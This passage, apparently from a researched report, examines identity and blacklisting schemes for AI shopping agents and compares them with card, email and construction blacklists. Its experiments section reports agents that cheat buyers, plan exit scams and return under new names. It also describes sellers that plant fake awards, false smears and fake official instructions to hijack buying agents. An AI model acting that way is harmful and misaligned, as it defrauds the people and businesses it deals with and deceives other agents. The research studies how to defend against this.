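On 10 September 2026 the three companies said they would make their checks work together. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three aims: to link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, to share certification requirements, and to monitor agents' transactions continuously. But each network keeps its own verification and decisions, and the companies have so far agreed only to "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". An Ant executive was more confident, telling CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not have to register again with the other two (quoted in Vaughn, *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, 2026).

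Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for the card networks, took comments on a draft framework for agent payments until 30 September and may add Know Your Agent features in later publications. In April, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced working groups on agent authentication and payments, according to McPherson's *Know Your Agent*. FIDO writes rules for other organisations to follow, so it would not admit or expel agents itself.

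Websites can also recognise agents without a card network. Under Web Bot Auth, which the web-security company Cloudflare promotes, an operator publishes its agent's public key on its own website, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. Visa's protocol uses the same kind of signature. Finextra compares Visa's registry to a guest list, whereas Web Bot Auth identifies the operator that sent the agent and the website decides whether to let the agent in.

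### Who can shut an agent out

Once Visa learns of an agent's misconduct, it can block the agent from paying with its customers' Visa tokens at any shop, even if the shops don't know about the misconduct or haven't agreed to take part. Visa checks the agent's signature whenever the agent asks for payment credentials, and can refuse the request at that point. Shops that look up the agent's key in Visa's registry could learn that it has been removed, while a shop that kept an old copy of the key might let the agent browse until it tried to pay.

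This solves two problems that have weakened joint sanctions since the time of the Maghribi traders: news spreads slowly, and some traders ignore the sanctions. It also makes a mistake more harmful. Visa's public guide sets out the approvals a company needs but no procedure for appealing against a refusal or removal. The joint announcement with Mastercard and Ant does not mention appeals either, or whether one network would have to act on another's decision to expel an agent. If an agent can register once and use all three, one expulsion could plausibly shut it out of all three.

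Ant's rating allows a milder penalty. A suspected agent could keep trading during an investigation but with less independence, for instance by having to ask its customer before each payment. This would reduce the harm from a false accusation. However, the rating is proprietary, so an operator may struggle to learn why its agent's score fell.

Under Web Bot Auth, no one can ban an agent from every website. An operator can withdraw its own key and a website can block an agent, but neither decision binds other websites. A cheating agent blocked by one shop can therefore move on to the next, and an honest agent blocked by mistake loses access only to that shop.

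### What a verified name proves

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared six mechanisms by which one AI agent might come to trust another.

| Mechanism | What the other side relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential signed by an issuer it trusts | The credential stays valid after the agent's conduct gets worse |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | The agent lies or overestimates its abilities |
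| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent ran or did | The agent proves that it correctly did something harmful |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | Nobody detects the misconduct, or the theft is worth more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Fake raters, new names, or a good agent that turns bad |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The agent does harm within the limits, or the limits make it less useful |

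Card networks rely mainly on a signed credential, which an agent receives when it registers, and a token that limits where and how much it can spend. These limits protect the user if the agent goes wrong. Language models can follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and a registered agent is as vulnerable to this as any other, but it still can't spend more than the user approved.

Hu and Rong state that a verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness. A company with a legal name and a tax number can still pass off a cheap model's summaries as an expensive one's. A verified name helps the customer sue or report the company only if the customer notices the substitution. Certification is also of limited use if the operator later switches models, so Hu and Rong recommend checking an agent again whenever its model or owner changes.

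Verification does help stop cheats from returning under new names. If a new identity requires a new company, $500 in fees and several weeks of approvals, a theft of 30 is unprofitable even if customers don't make newcomers do the 31 unpaid jobs in the earlier example. But a seller that takes five cents from each of 100,000 buyers makes $5,000, enough to cover the fees for ten new companies. To stop that seller, the issuer has to find out who owns the company. The required fields on Visa's registration form identify the company, and a contact person's name is optional, though Visa's other compliance checks may go further.

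Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough and that checks should be stricter for agents that could do more harm. An agent that only reads public information could rely on its own description. One that makes small payments would sign its instructions and post a small deposit, and one that could cause serious losses would have to prove what it ran. Reputation could affect an agent's ranking or how often others check its work, but even a highly rated agent would still be subject to the basic safeguards. They compared the designs on paper and did not test them on a working market, though the ratings on ERC-8004 support their caution about reputation.

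They also want small payments to be reversible. A cardholder can dispute a charge, whereas an x402 payment is normally final once the blockchain confirms it. A buyer with a right to a refund has less need to know the seller's history.

### Shops that refuse agents

A shop can turn away an agent that a card network has approved. Mastercard (2026) promotes its merchant tools partly by asking which agents and platforms should have access to a shop's products.

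In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon complained that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. It argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to deal with them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

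Amazon's complaint about the disguise is reasonable, since a shop that can't recognise an agent can't hold its operator responsible. But signed agents are also easier to block than disguised ones. If large shops use signatures mainly to keep competitors' agents out, operators will have good reason not to sign. Other shops would also be wrong to treat such a block as a bad reference, because it isn't evidence about the agent's honesty.

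### Privacy, small operators and borrowed names

With the customer's consent, Visa's protocol can pass the customer's email address, phone number and loyalty numbers to the shop along with the agent's signature. That makes checkout quicker, but it also lets the shop link purchases to a person when the customer may only have wanted to compare prices. The network sees the instruction behind a purchase as well as the payment.

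Hu and Rong warn that relying on a few issuers creates choke points. They also warn that AP2, a payments protocol from Google, PayPal and others, may concentrate power in the platforms that draw up its early lists of approved participants. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) objects to SAGA, a related scheme in which a central provider enforces the rules. The paper accepts that such a provider works well inside one organisation, but argues that organisations that distrust each other would then have one more party to trust. The Hansa used expulsion against competitors as well as cheats, and a card network that sells its own services for agents could be tempted to do the same.

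Small operators have the most trouble getting access. A student who sells weather forecasts for a cent each may have no company or tax number, and just connecting to Visa's test system takes about ten business days. Smaller providers can instead connect through what Visa calls an agent enabler, a company that registers with Visa, and they then don't need their own identifier for requesting tokens.

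The enabler is like the diamond dealer who answered for a visitor. If it has to pay for fraud by its customers, it will choose customers carefully. If it doesn't, it can earn fees by vouching for anyone, and shops will learn little from its endorsement. One bad customer could also cause the enabler to lose its own approval, which would hurt its honest customers too.

A criminal can also impersonate an agent by stealing its private key. The criminal's signatures then appear valid, and the honest operator gets the blame. Hu and Rong recommend credentials that expire quickly, so that a stolen or outdated one is useful only for a short time.

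### Tying an agent to a human being

Proof of personhood shows that a real and distinct human is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who it is. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, gives a credential to people who let a device called an Orb photograph their irises, and checks that no one enrolls twice. The person can prove to a website that they hold a credential without showing which one, and can let an AI agent use that proof.

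This is close to the one free pseudonym per person that Friedman and Resnick recommended. A website could give each human ten free requests a day, however many agents that person runs. The student with the weather forecasts could take part without a company. Sybil attacks would also be harder, since 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain would have needed 20 people instead of one source of money.

However, people can rent out their credentials. If someone who never expects to need theirs again will lend it for $20, a thief can profit by using it to steal $30. The price would rise if people needed the same credential for work or banking, but then being blacklisted by mistake would harm them far more. Someone identified by an eye scan could not replace that credential, whereas the owners of a company that loses its registration by mistake can start another company.

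A personhood scheme can give each website a different code for the same human, so that a shop can ban a cheat without learning their name and other shops cannot track that person across the web. But those shops can't recognise the cheat either, so the ban applies only at the shop that imposed it. The alternative is a single identity that works on every website. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that FIDO and a European project called WE BUILD see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in AI agents. If every shop saw the same identity, they could all refuse a cheat, but they could also combine their records of everything an honest person's agents had bought.

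## Experiments in which language-model agents rate and exclude one another

A bad record deters human traders who expect to lose business and care about losing it. It could reduce cheating among AI agents in three ways. An agent may work out that cheating now will lose it trade later. If the agent doesn't foresee that loss or care about it, its operator may still notice falling sales and rewrite its instructions, replace its model or switch it off. Even if nobody reacts, honest agents may become more common because dishonest ones run out of customers.

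Most experiments test whether agents behave differently when their own future trade depends on it. Researchers have language models play simple games with and without reputations, and compare how often the models cooperate.

### Twenty agents with and without reputations

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a reputation system called RepuNet on 20 agents, all running on the model GPT-4o mini. Their instructions made ten agents self-interested and ten altruistic. The agents played three games:

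- In the prisoner's dilemma, a game like Kandori's, two agents that cooperate get 3 each and two that cheat get 1 each. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing.
- In the electricity game, each agent chose whether to join an energy-saving programme that helped the community but was inconvenient for its members.
- In the investment game, one agent gave money to another, the money doubled, and the second agent could share it as promised or keep more.

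After each encounter, each agent wrote one short assessment of its partner and one of itself. It could pass on its opinion as gossip, and it decided whether to keep the partner as a contact. In the comparison runs, agents remembered their own encounters but wrote no assessments and spread no gossip. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity | Investment |
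|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

(The "gossip only" row is uncertain, because the paper's text puts those figures below 20%.)

The electricity game gives the clearest evidence that agents changed their behaviour. If 85% of the 20 agents (17) joined, at least seven of the ten self-interested agents must have joined. In the other two games, agents could avoid partners with bad reputations, so cooperation may have risen partly because cheats played less often.

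Gossip added only two to four percentage points, possibly because 20 agents meet often enough to learn about one another directly, unlike buyers and sellers in a large market.

The instructions may explain much of the result. Ren and colleagues told agents to judge a partner's reputation partly by its "inclination to help and cooperate with others", and to assess themselves by the same standard. An agent that gets this reminder after every encounter may cooperate without considering future trade. The comparison runs removed the reminders along with the reputations, so they can't separate the two effects. These runs also show how easily the set-up can sway a small model. Without reputations, only about four of the 20 agents joined the electricity programme, although ten were told to care about their community.

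Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma experiment with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reputations, cooperation was 95% on both models. Without them, it was 10% on Qwen3 Plus and 25% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect is therefore not unique to GPT-4o mini, but all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Gossip about strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether agents think about future trade, because it varied how much the future was worth. In its main game, one agent can give up an amount c to give another a larger benefit b. Each agent switches roles in the next round, and no pair meets twice. The recipient can't give anything back to the giver, but it can post a public message praising or criticising it.

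An agent that gives pays c now. If its good name earns it a gift in the next round, it receives b then. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

c ≤ δ × b

where δ is the discount factor. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, a self-interested agent should give as long as it values the next round at least a fifth as much as this one.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything. GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, all eight gave at least 60% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never giving to always giving.

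The reasoning models mostly did not give when the game had a known end, even with gossip. They also gave less when future rounds counted for less. A self-interested trader would do the same, so this is fairly good evidence that some AI agents respond to the value of future trade. But the reported scores imply that each agent had just four chances to give in the games that were supposed to go on forever. The models may also have been repeating the textbook answer to a familiar game.

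This experiment included false accusations, which few others do. Two attackers gave nothing, praised each other and accused honest agents of misconduct. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the attackers, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. However, the average could be high even if the others wrongly refused to help one honest agent. A real market may also have far more attackers. In the ERC-8004 registry, the raters that Xiong and colleagues flagged as likely false identities outnumbered all the others.

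Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents knew that 1 meant good, and several models did worse even then. ERC-8004's ratings could cause similar confusion, since raters use different scales.

### Sellers that plan to cheat before they leave

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop with GPT-4o playing both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good, which cost the buyer $4. Some markets had only ratings. In others, a seller could also stake $8 on its claim about a product's quality. If a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and it was false, the seller lost the stake, for a net loss of $2 on the sale.

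With ratings alone, an average of 46 out of 357 sales (about 13%) were fakes. When sellers also put up stakes, 14 out of 462 sales (3%) were fakes, and both buyers and sellers were better off. However, challenges never gave a wrong result, so honest sellers did not risk losing their stakes.

The sellers answered questions about their plans before they acted. In the markets with only ratings, every seller showed an intention to cheat near the end, and 63% showed one to come back under a new identity. The questions may have suggested these ideas, so the sales figures are better evidence.

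Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. In another set of runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers talk to one another and sent them messages about money troubles to tempt them into cheating. The markets with only ratings then averaged between 7 and 10 fakes, far fewer than the original 46. The conversation may have had more effect than the money troubles, but the experiment doesn't separate them. When the messages described a price war, stakes made no clear difference, with 8 fakes compared with 10.

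### A cheat with up to nine names

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested a cheat that changed its name. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. The cheat controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers could vote on a car after buying it. When fewer than 30% of a name's last ten votes were positive, the cheat replaced that name with a new one.

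Each new name started with a score of 80%, whereas Friedman and Resnick found it necessary to penalize newcomers. Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly avoided the cheat, although the high starting score should have made cheating easy. The cheat took less than 5% of all revenue when it held three of the twelve names, and between 10% and 17% when it held nine. With nine names held by the cheat, buyers also made fewer offers, about six a round instead of ten, though only three honest sellers were left.

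It is unclear how much the ratings helped. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the scores for the cheat's names fell to between 40% and 50%, but a car's price or description could also make buyers suspicious. Karten and colleagues ran some markets with the ratings hidden, which could have settled the question, but they report only the results with ratings visible. The cheat also could not vote for itself, whereas an operator on ERC-8004 can do so by opening another account.

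Of the experiments described here, this is the only one that tests new identities on leading models of 2026.

### How an operator might respond

None of these experiments includes an operator who reads an agent's bad record and decides what to do about it. This is a serious gap, because an operator could improve an agent even if the agent never thinks about its future.

Karten and colleagues show that changing an agent can be quick. They told buyers running on Gemini to compare each car's description with its price and the seller's reputation. The instruction cut the revenue share of a dishonest seller using six names by about 30%. In a separate market, sellers tended to undercut one another until they went bankrupt. About a day of training taught a small model to keep its prices above its costs, and the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87% during the training.

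An operator whose agent had earned bad reviews could presumably retrain it in a similar way. But opening a new account takes minutes, and if buyers trust new names as readily as they could in the car market, the operator has little reason to retrain it. A newcomer penalty would make retraining more attractive.

### When honest agents drive out cheats

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the more successful models spread. They had six models, including versions of Gemini 3, play four games in every possible pairing. All the models cheated in single games.

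The researchers then tried four ways to encourage cooperation: having players meet the same partner repeatedly, showing them the past conduct of new partners, letting them hand their decisions to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions. Contracts and mediation worked best. Players cooperated much less when their partners kept changing than when they met the same partner repeatedly, even though they could see each new partner's history.

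To simulate selection, the researchers let models that earned more than average become more common. In a simple version of this calculation,

new share = old share × own earnings / average earnings

Suppose half of the agents in a market are honest and half are cheats. Two honest agents that meet earn 2 each, and two cheats earn 1 each. When a cheat meets an honest agent, the cheat earns 3 and the honest agent earns nothing. Without records, honest agents earn 1 on average and cheats earn 2, so cheats grow from 50% of the market to 67%. With records, honest agents recognise cheats and cheat them back, so both earn 1. Honest agents then earn 1.5 on average and cheats earn 1, so honest agents grow from 50% to 60%. If cheats can take a new name before every meeting and honest agents trust strangers, earnings are the same as without records and cheats spread again.

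In CoopEval, selection raised cooperation considerably once the researchers added these arrangements. But they calculated this from games between a fixed set of models, with no false histories and no models taking new names. In a real market, selection would also favour any cheating that does not show up in the record, such as passing off a cheap model's summaries as an expensive one's.

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied cooperation across generations of language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues object that the games in that study had a known end, so purely self-interested agents had no reason to cooperate.

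### Fake awards and false warnings

Records can reward honest sellers only if buyers are hard to fool. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft with a simulated market in which AI agents chose restaurants and contractors for customers. Some sellers put false claims in their descriptions, such as a restaurant's invented Michelin listing and award nomination, or 50,000 satisfied customers and a made-up review. Sellers also warned that competitors' food was contaminated, or added text that looked like an official instruction to choose them.

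The tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the most forceful fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead. Fake awards and invented popularity drew extra payments from both small models, and fake instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest seller.

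In the most forceful instructions, the attacker claimed that named competitors had closed because of E. coli or were under investigation for credit card fraud. A buying agent that accepts these claims will refuse to deal with honest restaurants, as if they were blacklisted. The attacker needs only a few lines in its own description, and the victims may never find out why they lost the business.

The market had no independent ratings, so the experiment shows whether agents believe what sellers write about themselves. Forged ratings in a public registry may be harder to spot because they appear to come from separate customers. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Of the experiments covered here, the car market comes closest to testing newer models, but the cheating agent there lied about the cars, not about awards or reviews. Newer models may well be harder to fool, since the stronger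 models in Microsoft's test generally did better. But an operator buying a five-cent summary has good reason to use a small, cheap model for the purchase.

When several sellers made offers, even buying agents that used the stronger models chose the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. A buyer that accepts the first reasonable offer does not compare sellers' records, so a cheat can win the sale by answering faster than an honest competitor. An operator can reduce this risk by making its agent wait for several offers and check each seller's record before it pays.

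## Shared blacklists in card payments, email and construction hiring

Shared blacklists are much older than AI agents. Banks check one before they let a shop accept cards, and mail servers check several before they accept a message. For years, British construction firms secretly used another to decide whom to hire. The table compares the three, using the Spamhaus Blocklist as the example for email.

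| | MATCH (card payments) | Spamhaus Blocklist (email) | Consulting Association (construction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds a name | The bank or payment company that handled the merchant's cards | Spamhaus | The man who ran the list and the firms that subscribed |
| On what evidence | "Reason to believe" that one of eleven conditions applies | Spamhaus's own findings about spam | Whatever a firm chose to report, and press cuttings |
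| What users must do | Check the list, though they need not refuse | Nothing | No known duty |
| How long an entry lasts | Five years | Until Spamhaus removes it | No known limit |
| How to get off | Usually, persuade whoever made the entry that it was a mistake | Fix the problem and have the internet provider ask | No known procedure, since the list was secret |

### MATCH, a list of merchants who lost their accounts

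To accept cards, a shop needs an account with an acquirer, a bank or payment company that collects card payments for merchants. An acquirer that closes an account for certain reasons must report the shop to MATCH, short for Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants. (Mastercard has renamed it MATCH Pro, but The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, expects people to keep using the old name.)

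Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) gives eleven reasons for an entry, each with its own code. They include illegal sales, leaked card data and breaches of Mastercard's rules. Insolvency is also a reason, though a bankrupt merchant may not have cheated anyone. Identity theft is another, and Mastercard asks acquirers to take extra care in those cases because the name on the list may belong to a victim who doesn't know that someone else used it.

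Some reasons for listing a shop depend on numerical thresholds, such as the one for excessive chargebacks, which are sales that customers dispute and banks reverse. A shop meets this threshold if the number of chargebacks over three months exceeds 1.5% of the number of sales in the latest month and the chargebacks total at least $5,000. A furniture shop with 400 card sales a month would meet it with seven chargebacks totaling $5,000 or more.

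An acquirer that closes a merchant's account has five days to add the merchant to the blacklist. It needs only "reason to believe" that one of the conditions for listing applies, and the rules do not require it to hear from the merchant first.

Every acquirer must search the list before it signs up a merchant. The search covers the names of the business and up to five owners, along with addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers and email addresses. It also catches names that sound alike, such as "Lee" and "Leigh". An owner who opens a new company is therefore still linked to the old record, which makes whitewashing much harder than on ERC-8004. If another acquirer lists the merchant within a year after it signs up, the first acquirer can see an alert.

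Mastercard states that acquirers may accept a merchant on the list. Many still refuse because they expect a listed merchant to cost them more, just as a known cheat costs more to hire in Greif's model.

US regulators have made refusal compulsory for some companies. Nuvei, a payment processor, agreed in September 2026 to stop serving merchants on Mastercard's list, according to the *Joint Statement* (2026) by Ferguson and Meador, two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Payments Dive reports that another processor, Humboldt, accepted a similar ban a week later on merchants listed for fraud or excessive chargebacks. The National Law Review describes a third case, in which a court found that a processor had broken a 2015 settlement partly by serving certain merchants on the list. Legal orders can now require these companies to refuse a merchant on the basis of an acquirer's suspicion,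 even if the merchant never had a hearing.

Commissioners Ferguson and Meador warn that if payment processors were liable for every fraud by a merchant, however careful the processors had been, they would have to turn away legitimate merchants, including new businesses without a track record. The commissioners therefore want liability only for processors that knew of the fraud, should have known, or deliberately avoided finding out.

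Nobody can count the frauds that MATCH prevents, but cases of evasion give some indirect evidence of its effect. The FTC's *Humboldt Merchant Services* describes more than 1,000 merchants that were shell companies fronting for firms that billed people without permission. Fraudsters would hardly go to that trouble if losing access to card payments did not hurt them. But the shells got accounts, so a search for owners' names works only if the acquirer finds out who the real owners are.

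According to Equifax, Mastercard has also required acquirers since 24 July 2026 to start investigating a suspected scam merchant within three days, and to cut it off immediately if they confirm the scam. Acting faster should reduce the number of victims, but gives an honest merchant less time to explain.

### One restaurant's six years on the list

Table Steaks was a restaurant with pool tables in Edgewater, Colorado. Its card system began rejecting customers' cards on a Friday in June 1994, at the start of a busy tournament weekend, and the restaurant's bank did not explain why until Tuesday.

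*Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank, N.A* (Anderson, 2002), a South Dakota Supreme Court decision, describes how a restaurant lost its card account. In February and March, someone made twelve purchases there with two cards that may have been stolen, and Mastercard's computer approved them all. Mastercard later told the bank that over 8% of the restaurant's card sales had been fraudulent for two months in a row. The bank closed the account without a phone call rather than accept liability for any future fraud there. Closing the account also meant putting the restaurant on the list, then called the Combined Terminated Merchant File.

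The restaurant accepted Discover cards through a different company and had never had trouble with them, but that company also closed the restaurant's account because of the listing. Other banks turned the restaurant down until November 1997, when one agreed to take it with a joint guarantor. By then the restaurant had sued. The bank that had made the entry asked Mastercard to remove it, but Mastercard refused and kept it until July 2000. The restaurant learned of the removal only when a Mastercard representative mentioned it at the trial.

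The jury awarded $259,000, and the court upheld the award, stressing that neither company had told the restaurant about the suspected fraud or given it a chance to respond. MasterCard argued that it had been protecting its own interests, but the court held that this did not excuse improper conduct.

If one customer can do this with stolen cards, a competitor could do it deliberately. Seven people working for a rival of the furniture shop could each order a chair for $750 and then dispute the charge. The shop can contest the disputes, and it goes on the list only if its acquirer also closes the account, so getting it listed is harder than posting two false ratings on ERC-8004. But the entry would do more damage and last five years.

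### Why a merchant has to persuade the bank that listed it

Mastercard's rules allow it to remove an entry early only if the company that made the entry reports that it was a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security proves that it now meets the standard. A shop that has repaid its customers and dismissed a dishonest manager still has to wait out the five years. In the law-merchant model of Milgrom and colleagues, by contrast, a cheat could clear his name by paying the damages.

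An acquirer must answer a removal request within 30 days but can refuse it. Mastercard (2025) says in its privacy notice for MATCH that acquirers are responsible for the accuracy of their entries, and that it forwards people's requests to them where appropriate. This makes some sense because the acquirer has the evidence, but the acquirer also has little to gain by admitting a mistake, and an admission could help the merchant sue.

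Outside review can get a listing removed. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6127573*, a British company discovered in February 2024 that Barclays had listed it when closing its account in 2021. Barclays refused to remove the entry or explain it. The ombudsman, who settles such disputes without a court, agreed that Barclays could drop the company as a customer but held that listing it required stronger grounds. A merchant dropped by one bank can look for another, but a listing can make other banks refuse it too. In 2026 the ombudsman ordered Barclays to have the entry removed but awarded no compensation, because the company could not show how much business it had lost through the listing.

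An acquirer can also use the threat of a listing as leverage. Mastercard forbids acquirers from using the list, or threatening to use it, as a "collection tool" over minor matters. The dishonest judge in the law-merchant model was similarly tempted to use threats as leverage.

### Email blocklists

A mail server can check a blocklist each time another computer tries to deliver a message. It reverses the four parts of the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. It then adds the name of the list and looks up the result as if it were the name of a website. The lookup returns a code for the type of entry if the address is listed, and otherwise finds no such name. The server's owner decides how to treat a listed sender, for example by refusing the message or putting it in the spam folder.

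Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* defines a blocklist as a list of address ranges or other information, so one entry can cover many senders. Suppose a hosting company has a block of 256 addresses and rents one of them to a spammer. If a blocklist covers only that address, the spammer can move to the next one. If it covers the whole block, moving within the block doesn't help the spammer, but the other 255 customers can't deliver mail either. Their complaints give the hosting company a reason to expel the spammer, much as a medieval town had a reason to make its defaulters pay.

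The removal procedure for the Spamhaus Blocklist also works through the provider. According to Spamhaus, a listed sender should find out what the problem was, fix it permanently, and explain the solution to its internet provider's security staff. If the staff agree that the problem is solved, they send the removal request. An honest sender whose provider is slow or uninterested has to wait, or switch to another provider and get a new address. Spammers can switch too, whereas a merchant on MATCH applies to every new bank under the same owners' names.

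Spamhaus runs several blacklists, which include addresses for different reasons. Egressif describes one with about two million addresses of infected or hijacked computers. Its entries expire automatically, which suits a problem that the owner may fix within days. Another covers more than 1.4 billion addresses, about a third of all possible IPv4 addresses. Most users of these addresses have done nothing wrong. The addresses are listed because they are in ranges for ordinary customers, who are supposed to send mail through their provider's server instead of delivering it directly.

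A computer can therefore be on one list and missing from another without either list being wrong. Software that takes every entry as evidence of misconduct would treat a third of the internet as suspect. This mistake is easy to make because Spamhaus also offers a single query that checks four lists at once, and only the code in the answer shows which of them the address is on. Spamhaus announced changes after professional users complained that entries meant only as information created too much "noise".

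Blocklist operators use trap addresses, which belong to no real person, to catch companies that send unsolicited mail. A rival who knows one of these addresses could try to get an honest sender listed by signing the address up for the sender's newsletter. The sender can defend itself by asking each new subscriber to confirm by email, since nobody will answer from the trap address. Criminals also target senders who are already listed by offering to remove their entries for a fee. Spamhaus never charges for removal, and Egressif quotes its warning that any such offer is a scam.

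The owner of a mail server has a good reason to avoid an inaccurate list. Users complain when the list blocks mail they want, and the owner can switch to another list the same day. Banks have much less chance to discover such errors, because they seldom learn that a merchant they refused was honest. They also can't switch, because Mastercard requires them to use its own list.

### The secret file on British construction workers

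In February 2009, investigators from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, raided Ian Kerr's office in Droitwich. Kerr ran the Consulting Association, which kept files on construction workers. The files included names, addresses, newspaper clippings and remarks such as "ex-shop steward, definite problem", according to the ICO's *Construction employment deny list*. Hunton, a law firm, quotes another remark, "active communist". Many of the people in the files were union members or had raised concerns about health and safety.

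The regulator's announcement, reprinted as *ICO Seizes Covert Database Of Construction Industry Workers* (2009), put the number of workers at 3,213. Kerr seems to have run the list for more than fifteen years. The list may have grown out of an older one, since Building cites a 1993 *Guardian* report that Kerr had taken over part of the Economic League, which held workers' names for construction companies.

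SHP's *Secret database held personal information on construction workers* reports that the ICO named 45 firms, including some of Britain's largest builders, such as Balfour Beatty, Costain and Laing O'Rourke. Subscribers to the database paid £3,000 a year, plus £2.20 for each worker they looked up, and could add information about people they considered "troublesome".

Firms paid Kerr £478,937 between April 2006 and February 2009, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*. If all 45 firms had subscribed throughout, annual fees would have made up about £394,000 of that. The remaining £85,000 would have paid for nearly 39,000 checks, or more if some firms had left earlier. The firms evidently checked the list routinely when hiring.

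The construction blacklist gave the companies what they were paying for, since the ICO states that people in the database could not get work. Steve Acheson, an electrician from near Manchester, described the experience: "You've got a job, then you haven't got a job." MATCH and the email lists aim to protect the public from fraud and spam, but this list punished some people for trying to make building sites safer. It may also have put others in danger, since workers who suspect that complaints lead to unemployment have good reason to keep quiet about hazards.

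Almost any shared record of "troublesome" parties could also end up listing people who expose misconduct, because they are troublesome to whoever committed it. If a seller of AI services could add buyers to a blacklist, it might list those who test its summaries and publish the results.

The workers could not respond to the claims in their files because they did not know the files existed. Most people on the list were still unaware of it in November 2013, more than four years after the raid, when the ICO wrote to 1,200 of them (The Construction Index, *Information Commissioner reaches out to blacklist victims*, 2013). Abun ben Zedaka, the Maghribi trader who was accused of taking a gentleman's money, had heard the accusation and could write letters in his defence.

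According to theHRDIRECTOR's *Regulations in force outlawing union blacklisting*, Kerr paid a £5,000 fine, about 1% of what the firms had paid him in the last three years. The ICO threatened 17 firms with enforcement notices and eventually issued 14. Six went to companies in the Balfour Beatty group, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B UK E-news, Issue 93*. Firms later offered victims up to £100,000 each while denying legal liability, according to IBTimes UK's *ICO to Contact 1,200 Potential Blacklisted UK Construction Workers*. In 2016 three unions settled with the firms for millions of pounds.

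### Legal rights of those on a list

The operator of an AI agent is sometimes a company and sometimes an individual, and the law treats the two differently.

Excluded companies can use competition law, which restricts agreements between firms not to deal with somebody. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, and that the lack of a hearing did not determine whether it was legal. The expulsion would have been automatically illegal only if the member had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. Otherwise, a court has to weigh the actual effect on competition.

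By that standard, a few small buyers who share a list of sellers that cheated them are probably safe. A group of large sellers that uses a list to keep out a cheaper competitor runs a much greater risk. An operator excluded by mistake gets little help from competition law if the mistake did not harm competition.

Contract and tort law can help in such cases. Table Steaks won on the grounds that the bank had not acted in good faith, and that the bank and Mastercard had unjustifiably interfered with Table Steaks' relations with its customers and other banks. But the case took more than five years from filing to final judgment, and an operator that earns five cents a job could not afford such a lawsuit.

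Individuals in the United States have an easier remedy when the record is a consumer report, the kind that lenders, insurers and employers use to judge a person. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, they can see their file and dispute errors. The agency that keeps the file normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it cannot verify. A lender or employer that refuses someone because of a report must say so and name the agency. None of the three lists described above offered as much protection. However, the Act covers only human beings, so a company could not use it to challenge its entry on a merchant blacklist.

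Data-protection law similarly distinguishes individuals from companies. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6147081*, a sole trader asked the payment company Square for the personal data it held about him and discovered that it had put him on MATCH. In the Service's *DRN-5631811*, a limited company complained that the processor Worldpay had put it on Visa's equivalent list, and the ombudsman noted that companies have weaker rights to information than individuals do.

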